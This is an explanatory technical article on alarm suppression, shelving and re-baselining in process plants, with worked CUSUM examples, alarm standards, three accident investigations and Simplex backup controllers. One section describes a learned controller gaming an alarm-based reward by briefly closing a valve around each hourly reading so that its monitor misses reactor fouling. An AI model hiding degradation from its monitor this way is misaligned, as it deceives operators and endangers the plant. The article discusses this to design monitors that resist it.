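Some of these functions hide an alarm, while others stop the software from generating it. *Alarm shelving and suppression* describes both kinds in the control software WinCC OA. A shelved alarm disappears from the operator's screen but remains active, and a timer brings it back. Suppression by design, which engineers configure in advance, prevents the alarm from arising.

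Shelving a slow monitor's alarm does little harm to detection as long as the shelving expires. The CUSUM on residuals with h = 8 raises its alarm at about hour 193. If the operator shelves the alarm for two consecutive weeks, it returns at hour 529, which still leaves time for cleaning. A third week would delay it until hour 697, after the deadline of hour 664.

Loosening the settings delays a single-reading alarm far more than a CUSUM. Lowering the limit on the valve reserve from 20% to 12% delays the typical alarm from around hour 330 to around hour 730. Doubling the CUSUM's threshold h delays its alarm by only 34 hours, and doubling its allowance k delays it by 109.

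### Alarm floods and the case for suppression

After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, a presidential commission complained that more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes and that the plant had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019).

*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports alarm counts from 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. The average was 2.3 alarms per 10 minutes, or about 330 a day. The industry guide EEMUA 191 recommends fewer than one per 10 minutes in steady operation, and about a third of the consoles achieved that. A British survey published in 2000 had found an average of about five per 10 minutes. The 2005 figures are now more than 20 years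 old, and they were probably lower than the industry's typical alarm rates even then, because the companies had data more readily available for their better consoles.

The peaks were much worse, with 24 of the 37 consoles having at least one 10-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The same research programme estimated from recordings of operators in simulator training that an operator needs about a minute per alarm during a burst. At that pace, an operator can answer only about ten of 100 alarms in 10 minutes. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in 10 minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes.

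Alarm rates can be even higher on drilling rigs. The Chemical Safety Board cites a 2017 conference paper that reported from 6,000 to more than 50,000 alarms a week on modern offshore rigs, or roughly 6 to 50 every 10 minutes.

A slow monitor adds very little to this load, but its alarm is easy to miss among the others. At 2.3 alarms per 10 minutes, the CUSUM's alarm at hour 193 would be one of about 2,700 that the operator had received since fouling began. Keeping the monitor's false alarms within the budget set before use reduces the need for suppression, but that budget doesn't limit alarms from other sources.

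### What the standards allow and require

According to InTech (2019), the 2009 edition of the American standard ISA-18.2 was the basis for the first edition of the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014, which was then refined into the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. The 2022 edition of the IEC standard, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, adopted some of the 2016 changes. EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), is a guide rather than a standard. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the British safety regulator HSE, lists the IEC standard as relevant good practice and EEMUA 191 as a related document.

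None of the three forbids suppression. The IEC standard has separate requirements for shelving, taking alarms out of service and suppression by design. It also has requirements for shelving records and returning alarms to service, and it covers unauthorised suppression under performance monitoring. EEMUA 191 covers when shelving is allowed, the authorisation of suppression, deadbands, delay timers and software that automatically sheds alarms during a flood.

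ISA-18.2 is meant to make suppression less necessary by reducing the number of alarms. As the CSB summarises it, a plant first writes an "alarm philosophy", a document that sets the aims and rules of its alarm system. In a step called rationalisation, staff then check that each proposed alarm is meant for the operator, indicates an abnormal condition or a malfunction, and needs a timely response. Alarms that qualify get a limit, a priority and an expected operator action.

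A warning of slow fouling fits these rules badly. The operator has two weeks or more to respond, and the right response is usually to call maintenance. A rationalisation team could reasonably reject it as an alarm, or give it a low priority, since EEMUA 191 bases priority partly on the time left before the consequence.

Performance targets can also give staff a reason to dismiss alarms about slow degradation. Emerson, a control-system maker, counts an alarm as stale once it has been active for more than 24 hours, and gives fewer than five stale alarms on any day as a typical target. A justified fouling alarm would stay active for the two weeks it takes to arrange cleaning, so staff could improve the plant's score by dismissing it.

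It is better to send the warning to a named maintenance engineer as well as the control room. The IEC standard covers alarms presented to the operator through the control system, so a warning that goes only to an engineer may fall outside its rules on suppression, in which case the plant would have to write its own rules.

### How people respond when most alarms are false

In laboratory experiments that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The rest tended to answer all of the alarms or none. The result gives a rough idea of how much false alarms reduce operators' responses, though a laboratory session is a poor model of months in a control room.

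The plant in the previous section has two real losses and twelve false alarms a year, so one alarm in seven is true. An operator who behaved like most of the participants would answer only one real alarm in seven. If false alarms fell to one a year, the same operator would answer two real alarms in three.

The actual share of false alarms may be far higher. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz estimates that 99 in 100 leak-detection alarms are false. His figure is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it helps explain the pipeline accident described below.

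### Three investigated accidents

#### Taum Sauk, 2005

The failure of Taum Sauk, a pumped-storage power station in Missouri, closely resembles the slow sensor drift discussed earlier. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the upper reservoir. Water ran over the wall, the embankment gave way, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes.

Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, a report for the federal energy regulator, found that the pipe housing the water-level sensors had shifted and pulled the sensors upwards, so they read too low. The readings became erratic in early August. On 27 September staff found the water within four inches of the top of the wall. They took one of the three sensors out of the average and added 0.4 feet to the reading from the other two. In October staff noticed that the pipe had moved, and lowered the level at which the pumps would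 stop by 2 feet.

Both corrections were fixed amounts, but the error kept growing. On 13 December a pressure gauge in the power station read 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors, although the two had agreed closely in the first three months of the year. Comparing them regularly while the pumps were off would have exposed the drift. Hendron and colleagues blame the final overfilling mainly on a further shift of about 2 feet the evening before, so the drift was not entirely gradual.

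Two backup probes should still have stopped the pumps. In December 2004 engineers changed the logic so that both probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds, whereas one wet probe had been enough before. Someone also raised the probes until the upper one stood higher than the lowest part of the wall, so the water could overflow without reaching it.

Accounts differ on why the probes were raised. Hendron and colleagues found no record of when or why it was done, but they quote an internal email suggesting that staff chose the levels to avoid nuisance trips from waves. According to the Southeast Missourian, a state commission's report says the plant's manager and a contractor moved the probes, and it quotes an engineer who also thought waves were the likely reason. St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007) describes a highway patrol report that says employees of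 Ameren, the plant's owner, wanted to fill the reservoir higher and generate more power. If the commission's report is right that the probes were moved a year before the collapse, the plant had lost its last automatic protection months before the main sensors' readings became erratic.

#### Pryor Trust, 2018

Five workers died when a gas well in Oklahoma blew out and caught fire on 22 January 2018. Gas had been entering the well for hours, so the safety margin shrank much faster than it does with fouling, but not instantly. The CSB concluded from the rig's data that the driller had switched off the entire alarm system at 6:30 the previous evening. It stayed off for the 14 hours before the blowout, across two drillers' shifts, except for 20 seconds the next morning. The company that supplied the data warned that it had never compiled such a record and had not validated the method.

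Nobody knows why the drillers kept the system off. A plausible reason is that its settings were suited to drilling, and most of the alarms were irrelevant while the crew was pulling pipe out of the well and doing other work. The drilling contractor had not specified alarm settings for those operations. The contractor's policy required an alarm when the volume of drilling fluid changed by 5 barrels, but the alarms were actually set for a loss of 40 barrels or a gain of 15.

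The Chemical Safety Board found that leaving the alarm system on would probably not have helped, because most of the alarms would have had nothing to do with the gas. It recommended state-based alarms, which here could have meant switching off the fluid-tank alarms while the tanks were not in use. The Board has since closed one of its recommendations because new drilling-industry guidance, which covers such alarms, exceeded what it had asked for (CSB, 2025).

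#### Enbridge, 2010

An Enbridge pipeline ruptured in Michigan during a planned shutdown on 25 July 2010. The leak alarms worked, but staff took them for signs of column separation, a harmless gap of vapour in the oil, and did not learn of the rupture for 17 hours. In that time they restarted the pipeline twice, which released 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons that escaped, according to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

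The explanation had some basis. The same line had had three column separations in the previous 12 months, as Inside Climate News reports, and the first leak alarm cleared by itself once the oil stopped flowing. But staff held to the explanation through two shift changes, despite a great deal of contrary evidence. During the first restart, they pumped in oil at about 396,000 gallons an hour for nearly an hour, and the terminal at the far end received only about 71,000 gallons. An analyst told the shift leader that the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation. A rule limited such operation to 10 minutes, but staff used a draft procedure that allowed more time.

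The pipe lost safety margin over years before it suddenly ruptured. A 2005 inspection found six crack-like defects, which Enbridge left unrepaired because its engineering assessment did not call for excavation. No leak alarm could have revealed the defects, because the pipe did not leak until it burst.

### Readings that disappear, and trends that operators correct

If software drops the readings taken during suppression, it loses data when margins are thin. Suppose the monitor in the invented plant skips every reading below 24% because another alarm has marked the plant as abnormal. When the true average reserve is 24%, the monitor records half the readings, and they average 25.6%. When the true average is 20%, it records only about 2% of them, with an average of 24.7%. The recorded average cannot fall below 24%, even as the true average approaches the unsafe limit.

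Gaps at random times would do much less harm because the readings are autocorrelated. In the invented plant, a single reading after a 12-hour gap provides almost 90% as much evidence about a lasting shift as 12 hourly readings would have. To predict that reading correctly, the software has to multiply the last deviation before the gap by 0.9¹² (0.28) instead of 0.9.

Suppressing an alarm in certain operating states can have the same effect as dropping readings. Suppose engineers suppress the valve alarm on hot days because the valve is ten percentage points further open on those days. By hour 500, fouling has reduced the reserve to 20% on an ordinary day and 10% on a hot one. The alarm would be off on the days when the reactor reached its unsafe limit.

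Operators can also hide a trend by doing their job well. Suppose they cut throughput by 1% each time the valve reserve falls by half a percentage point. Each cut restores the half point, and fouling uses it up again in 25 hours. The uncorrected reserve would stay between 29.5% and 30% for weeks, while the reserve corrected to a constant load would keep falling.

Counting the operators' cuts would reveal the fouling that the uncorrected reserve does not show, even earlier than the CUSUM would. If operators of a clean reactor make such a cut about once every 200 hours, five cuts within 125 hours would happen by chance in only about one in 2,000 such periods. Counting works here because the operators respond to every half-point of loss, whereas the safety filter discussed earlier intervened too rarely for a count to reveal the problem in time.

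### What re-baselining does to the next alarm

Re-baselining replaces the baseline with recent data, so the present state counts as normal. Its effect can be calculated from the noise-free formula for the CUSUM score on residuals. The average standardised residual rises by 0.0023 an hour, so the score is 0.0023·s²/2 at s hours after it leaves zero. It leaves zero at hour 109 and reaches the alarm threshold, h = 8, about 84 hours later, at hour 193.

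Suppose the operator dismisses it and the software resets the score to zero but keeps the old baseline. The residuals are still high, so the score starts rising at once. It reaches 8 again when

0.0023·(s² − 84²)/2 = 8,

which gives s = 84·√2, or about 118. That is only about 35 hours after the first alarm. The nth alarm comes at hour 109 + 84·√n, so the intervals keep shrinking. By hour 664 there would have been more than 40 alarms, the last of them about six hours apart.

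If the software instead re-baselines after each dismissal, the average residual returns to zero and the calculation starts over. Alarms then come every 193 hours, at hours 193, 386 and 579, and the fourth, at hour 772, is too late. Each alarm shows a loss of only about 3.9 points since the latest baseline, though the reactor has lost 11.6 points by the third.

Three such alarms are also easy to mistake for chance. A clean reactor with this threshold gives a false alarm every 738 hours on average, so it would produce three or more in 664 hours about 6% of the time. With scatter included, the real alarms would come closer together, perhaps every 120 hours, which would allow five before the deadline. Repeated alarms are much stronger evidence at a higher threshold. At h = 18.4, re-baselining leaves only two alarms before the deadline, at hours 236 and 472, but two false alarms within three weeks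 would be extremely unlikely, since a clean reactor should give only one in 16 years on average.

The operator's habits make the difference larger. If an operator has a one in seven chance of answering each alarm, independently of the others, the chance of answering at least one of three is 37%. With more than 40 alarms, it is over 99%. The Enbridge accident suggests that 99% is too high, because people who have explained away one alarm are likely to explain away the next in the same way.

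A baseline that updates itself can be worse than one that people reset. Suppose the software moves the baseline b a small part of the way towards each new reading:

b_t = b_{t−1} + (x_t − b_{t−1})/τ.

Here τ is the memory of the baseline in hours. On a steady ramp, the baseline eventually rises as fast as the readings and stays behind them by a constant amount. That amount is the hourly drift times τ, which in standardised residuals is 0.0023·τ. The CUSUM responds only if it exceeds k, so τ has to be greater than

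0.25 / 0.0023 ≈ 109 hours.

With a shorter memory, the noise-free score stays at zero. At τ = 109, the baseline always lags the readings by about 2.2 points of valve travel, whether the reactor has lost 5 points or 18. Scatter will still cause an occasional alarm, but no more often at hour 900 than at hour 300, and lowering h would only add false alarms.

| Treatment of the baseline | First alarm | Second alarm |
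|---|---|---|
| Kept after dismissal | hour 193 | hour 227 |
| Replaced after each dismissal | hour 193 | hour 386 |
| Updates itself, τ = 300 hours | hour 247 | hour 297 |
| Updates itself, τ below 109 hours | only by chance | only by chance |

A longer memory restores detection at this rate of fouling, but slower fouling needs an even longer memory. At half the rate, the minimum τ doubles to 218 hours. Self-updating baselines are useful for finding sudden faults in a plant whose normal state varies, but they are unsuitable as the only reference for detecting a slow loss.

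### AI assistants and controllers that avoid alarms

AI can help with alarm floods. ABS, a ship classification society, expects it to help filter and prioritise alarms. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant warns operators before an alarm occurs. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average. That may be enough time to correct a process upset, but it is too short to arrange cleaning for the invented reactor, which takes 336 hours.

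Ranking software can place important alarms too low if it learns from what operators did in the past. If an operator dismissed three fouling alarms, the software would treat them as examples of unimportant alarms and rank the fourth one lower, making the operator less likely to see it. Engineers can avoid this by training the software on later inspection findings, although for a slow loss of margin these may arrive months after the alarm.

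A learned controller can suppress alarms more directly if its reward depends on them. Suppose its score is the value of production minus a penalty for every alarm. It can avoid the penalty by reducing production until a crew has cleaned the reactor, or by any action that keeps the monitored signal normal without restoring the margin. Training favours whichever option loses less production, and restoring a margin usually loses more than changing a reading does. The controller can learn to change the reading without intending to deceive anyone.

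In the invented plant, the monitor reads the valve once an hour. The controller could hide 200 hours of fouling by closing the valve by 4 points for six minutes around each reading. In the simple loop described earlier, this would raise the reactor temperature by only about 2 °C for a few minutes. The controller would need an input, such as a clock, from which it could learn when the readings occur. Reading the valve at random times or averaging its position over the whole hour would prevent this.

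Leaving alarms out of the reward is sensible but not enough. If engineers test ten versions of a controller and keep the one with the fewest alarms, they select for the same behaviour that a penalty for alarms would train.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, discuss a similar problem in self-improving robots. If the component that approves changes also judged changes to itself, it could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better. They therefore call for an evaluator that the robot's improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify, and a fixed set of tasks for comparing successive versions. In a plant, the equivalents would be a monitor that the controller cannot influence and a fixed baseline.

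### Keeping detection alive during suppression

The monitor should keep calculating its score while the alarm is suppressed. A shelved alarm then returns as soon as the shelving expires, with a higher score than before. The software should also store every reading and mark those taken during suppression. At Pryor Trust, the rig's data system kept recording while the alarms were off, so investigators could work out which alarms would have sounded.

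Every suppression should have an expiry time. In the invented plant, a fouling alarm occurs at hour 193 and the deadline is hour 664, so the total time that alarm is shelved must not exceed 471 hours. A limit of one week (168 hours), with a second person's approval for any extension, would stay well within this. Raised alarm limits and disabled alarms need expiry times too, because people forget them more easily than a shelved alarm that returns by itself.

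Suppressions are also data about the plant, so the log should record who made each one, why, when it expires and the valve reserve at the time. An engineer can then count suppressions in the same way as operators' interventions. For example, three dismissals at reserves of 26%, 22% and 18% would together show a downward trend. At Taum Sauk, investigators could not establish from the records when the probes had moved.

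The most effective protection against re-baselining is a second CUSUM that always uses the original baseline. The updated CUSUM can detect sudden changes while the fixed one measures the total loss of margin. The fixed one will also respond to harmless permanent changes, such as a new pump, so someone must be able to approve a new reference after a repair or modification. Neither the controller nor the ranking software should have permission to approve a new reference or to change k, h or the list of suppressed alarms.

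A plant that cannot run two tests can limit how far its baseline may move in total. If the limit in the invented plant were 4 points, the operator could re-baseline after the first alarm, which would move the baseline by 3.9 points. At the second alarm, at hour 386, the software would block another re-baseline and require an inspection, leaving 278 hours before the deadline.

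## Responding to an alarm and restarting the monitor

After an alarm, an engineer should first estimate how much time is left and then look for the cause, because the time left determines how long the search can take. In the invented plant, the CUSUM with the plant-wide threshold of h = 18.4 raises its alarm at about hour 236, when the average valve reserve has fallen from 30% to 25.3%.

### When the loss began and how much time is left

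The quickest estimate of the starting time is the last hour at which the CUSUM score was zero. On a slow ramp, this estimate is much too late. In the invented plant, the noise-free score gives hour 109 instead of hour 0. The GLR test for a ramp, suggested earlier, should do better. Perry and Pignatiello found that when the drift is linear, the best estimate is one that assumes a trend.

*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) shows how to calculate a range of plausible starting times after an alarm from any monitor. One version simulates a change at each possible starting time, runs the same monitor on the simulated data, and keeps the starting times for which the real data do not look unusual. In a test with a sudden shift of one standard deviation, ranges designed to be right 90% of the time contained the true start in about 91% of runs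 and included nine to ten readings on average. The guarantee applies only if the alarm is real. For fouling, the engineer would also have to simulate ramps, since these tests used sudden changes.

Fouling starts at a known time, the last cleaning, which makes its rate easier to estimate. If the engineer fits a line that starts at 30% at hour 0, the 236 readings give the slope with a standard error of about 0.004 points an hour. The true slope of 0.02 points an hour leaves 428 hours before someone has to order cleaning. A slope two standard errors steeper would bring the reserve to 10% at hour 714 and leave 142 hours. The engineer should plan for the shorter time, which is still almost six days.

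### Finding the cause

The checks start with the sensors because a sensor error would distort every later check. If the reactor's temperature sensor read 2.4 °C too high, the controller in the simple loop would open the valve by about 4.7 points and trigger the same alarm as the fouling. The independent sensor recommended earlier would reveal the error.

If the sensors are right, a heat balance can show whether the plant or the demand has changed. The cooling water removes heat in proportion to its flow times its temperature rise. Suppose the flow is proportional to the valve opening and the water previously warmed by 10 °C. With the valve 4.7 points further open, the flow is about 7% higher. If the water now warms by only 9.4 °C, it removes the same heat as before, so the cooling surface has become less effective. If it still warms by 10 °C, the reaction is releasing more heat and the load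 correction has not fully accounted for the increase.

A changed controller is harder to test for on the live plant. The valve opening needed to hold 180 °C does not depend on the controller, so an update can reduce the average reserve only by changing the setpoint or the use of other equipment. The engineer should check the logs for both changes. Comparing the old and new versions on the simulator is more practical than running them in turn on the plant, which would take about 25 days per version to establish a difference of one point.

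| Finding | Likely cause | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor disagrees | sensor drift | recalibrate or replace the sensor |
| Same heat removed, more water used | fouling or another plant fault | maintenance |
| More heat removed | higher demand | reduce the load, or correct for it |
| Setpoint or use of other equipment changed with an update | changed controller | backup controller or previous version |

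### What speaks for each response

Maintenance is the only response that restores cooling lost to fouling, but it costs money, reduces production and takes two weeks to arrange.

A wider operating margin leaves more time for cleaning. If the alarm had come only at hour 800, cleaning would have been 136 hours too late. Each 1% cut in throughput gains 25 hours, so a cut of about 5.5% would have made up the delay.

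Retuning helps when a loop has become sluggish but still has enough reserve. If each point of valve travel removes 20% less heat, raising the controller's gain by 25% restores the original speed of response, but it does not restore any valve travel.

Retraining the controller makes sense when the plant has changed permanently and the new state is acceptable, such as after a catalyst change. It is a poor first response to fouling, because a controller trained on the fouled reactor may only get better at using the remaining reserve. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that restoring a robot's earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault.

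A backup controller is the right choice when the learned controller itself behaves wrongly, or when nobody can explain what it is doing. The backup can take over immediately, but it is usually less efficient.

### Simplex: handing over while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture is the standard way to arrange such a backup. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two runs the system. The architecture's original purpose was to let engineers safely test and update controllers on running systems.

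The learned controller may stay in charge only while the backup could still recover the plant. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the backup would keep the plant within its limits from that state onward. Some safe states are not recoverable. A reactor at 195 °C is still below its trip limit, but if the temperature is rising quickly, even a fully open valve may not stop the rise in time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) therefore requires the backup to take over before the system leaves the safe operating region.

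The monitor must also allow for its own reaction time. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common rule is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. If the reactor can warm by at most 0.5 °C a minute and the monitor decides every six minutes, the switch has to come 3 °C before the edge of the region.

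Fouling shrinks the recoverable region. Suppose a disturbance would warm the reactor by 12 °C if the valve stayed still. Each point of valve travel lowers the temperature by half a degree, so the backup needs 24 points to bring it back to 180 °C. A clean reactor has 30 points in reserve, but after hour 300 the average reserve is below 24. The temperature may then keep rising if the reaction speeds up as it warms. A switching rule calculated for the clean reactor would still count the fouled reactor's state as recoverable, because the temperature before the disturbance is 180 °C in both cases.

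Simplex can't replace the monitor for slow losses of safety margin. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A fouled surface or a drifting sensor affects the backup controller too.

A boundary that adapts to present conditions may help. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that overestimating the recoverable region is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the backup take over too early and reduces performance. They analyse several backup controllers in advance and let the monitor construct the region that fits the present conditions. On a mobile robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Engineers could try this in a plant by including the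 degree of fouling among the conditions, but the robot tests provide no evidence that it would work there.

Switching to a backup controller can itself disturb the process. If a PID backup in the invented plant started from the valve's usual position at hour 236, it would close the valve by 4.7 points and could warm the reactor by more than 2 °C. It should start from the valve's present position. He and Schumann leave such transients to future work, but their aircraft system avoids rapid switching by waiting until image quality has been poor for ten seconds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum time under the backup before the learned controller returns, so that the system settles first.

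While the backup controller is running the system, *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) records what the learned controller would have done and retrains it on those samples. It can then return control to the learned controller. Retraining may correct a fault in the controller, but it would not restore cooling that a reactor has lost to fouling.

In some plants, the backup is an operator controlling the valve in manual mode. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. Operators in these plants need regular practice in manual operation.

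### An automatic response: the district heating study

Mallick and colleagues automated both the diagnosis of poor control and the response to it. In their simulated district heating network, a model predictive controller with a neural-network model set the heating station's outlet water temperature every five minutes. It had to supply five consumers at the lowest cost while keeping flow and temperature within limits.

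The monitor calculated eight features over windows of 12 hours: the mean and variance of the heat generated per unit of demand, of its cost, of constraint violations and of total demand. The baseline came from 35 days of acceptable operation. The monitor then measured how far each new set of features, z, was from the baseline by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

T² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ contains the baseline means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, T² is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.

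Mallick and colleagues set the threshold at 15.51, which normally distributed features would exceed 5% of the time. They call this choice an "informed heuristic" because the features were not strictly normal. With two separate windows a day, a 5% rate would mean a false alarm about every ten days. They required three days of persistent violation before the controller adapted, which makes false alarms much rarer.

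The software first responded by using reinforcement learning to adjust extra terms in the controller's cost and constraints, without changing the neural network. If the distance stopped falling while still above the threshold, the software identified a new process model from fresh data and reset the extra terms to zero. Mallick and colleagues regard a new model as the more robust remedy, but collecting the data for it may disturb the plant or require disconnecting it.

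| Case | Change after three days | What restored acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | water leaves the station 1 °C cooler than the controller requests | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | demand moves outside the model's data, making it slightly inaccurate | reinforcement learning |
| 3 | demand moves further, making the model very inaccurate | a new model, after reinforcement learning had failed |

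In cases 1 and 2, the distance was consistently below the threshold after eight days. The controller had become more conservative and restricted temperature swings to avoid violating constraints. In case 2 this slightly reduced efficiency.

The study supports trying a small adjustment before a new model, but its evidence comes from three simulated experiments with sudden changes. A slow ramp would take longer to trigger a response. Suppose the valve reserve in the invented plant were one of eight unrelated features and the other seven stayed the same. The average distance would pass 15.51 at around hour 230, and the three-day rule would delay any action until after hour 300. If the response is cleaning, that is early enough.

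In Case 1, the controller learned to compensate for the one-degree loss, so the monitor classified its behaviour as acceptable again even though the loss remained. In a fouled reactor, as with a retrained certificate, the alarm could stop while the valve reserve kept falling. An automatic scheme should therefore report every adaptation to an engineer and keep the alarm on valve reserve active.

The distance is also the same for a gain in margin as for an equal loss. Reserves of 38% and 22% are both four standard deviations from the clean mean of 30%, so each gives T² = 16 on that feature alone. A reactor with a better cooling surface could therefore trigger relearning as easily as a fouled one. A one-sided CUSUM on the reserve avoids this problem because it detects only losses.

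### When to restart, and on whose authority

After a successful cleaning, the engineer resets the CUSUM score to zero, keeps the original baseline, and checks that the reserve has returned to its original 30%. If the surface stays clean for a week, the week's average has a standard error of about 0.65 points, which is small enough to show a shortfall of 3 points clearly but not one of half a point. Engineers should therefore compare the reserve after each cleaning or controller update with the original baseline, not only with the reserve after the previous one.

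A new baseline is justified when the plant or controller has changed permanently, someone has identified the change, and the remaining margin is still sufficient. Too many alarms are not a sufficient reason, since unjustified re-baselining can hide the whole loss, as the previous section showed. Before approving a new baseline, the plant should have the following evidence:

- an independent measurement confirms the sensors;
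- the cause is known, and any repair has worked;
- a fit over several weeks shows no remaining drift;
- engineers have recalculated the deadline from the new starting point;
- the monitor has again passed its simulated ramps with the current controller.

Recalculating the deadline may show that the new baseline cannot be used. If a cleaned reactor returned only to 27%, it would have 17 points left, which would last 850 hours at the usual rate. The latest useful alarm would then come at hour 514 instead of hour 664.

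A new controller version can also invalidate the old model of the residuals. If the update raised the correlation between hourly readings from 0.9 to 0.93 and left the innovations the same, the long-run variance of the residuals would double and false alarms would become much more frequent. Zhou and colleagues warn that recalibration needs evidence from the updated system, and that raising thresholds merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. They also want engineers to assess the controller, monitor and backup together. Test results used to choose an update, they point out, cannot also serve as an independent final evaluation of it.

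The old monitor should keep running beside the new one while new data accumulate. Estimating the autocorrelation properly takes about 1,900 hours of clean data, and a plant shouldn't be without a working alarm for that long.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish accepting an update as an improvement from authorising the physical system to run with it. A plant can divide the work in the same way. The controller's developers or supplier may propose the new baseline, but a process-safety engineer who did not develop the update should approve it, and the person responsible for operations should agree. The record should name both people and keep the old baseline so that a later investigator can reverse the decision.

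### Legal and standards duties as of December 2026

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, covers the reactor's interlock. A new trip limit, sensor or logic for the interlock therefore falls under that standard. Re-baselining a separate monitor does not alter the interlock, but if the plant's risk assessment assumes that the monitor keeps trips rare, engineers should review that assessment too.

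The CISA guidance of 3 December 2025, which is not legally binding, lists model drift as a risk to safety and availability and notes that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. Its principles call for testing AI models continuously, establishing oversight mechanisms, and including AI in incident response plans. It also warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause further errors, so adding monitors without setting a limit on false alarms would be a poor way to follow the guidance.

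The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and its new dates do not depend on when technical standards appear.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems in use, with a voluntary template |
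| 2 December 2027 | duties begin for listed high-risk uses, including those in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | duties begin for AI in products under listed EU safety laws; equivalent rules for machinery are due under its own regulation |

It is less certain whether a learned plant controller counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure, which may fit a district heating network better than a chemical reactor. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's explanatory text, systems intended solely for performance optimisation or automation do not meet the first condition. A controller installed to save steam would probably not meet it, but could still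 qualify if its failure endangered people. An AI-based safety monitor meets the first condition more clearly than the controller it monitors.

Retraining could also change a controller's legal position. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date become subject to the new duties only if their design changes significantly. The provider then has to meet all of them, including the conformity assessment. The recital explaining this rule does not mention retraining, so a plant that expects to retrain its controller after alarms should ask the supplier before that date whether an update would count as a significant change.
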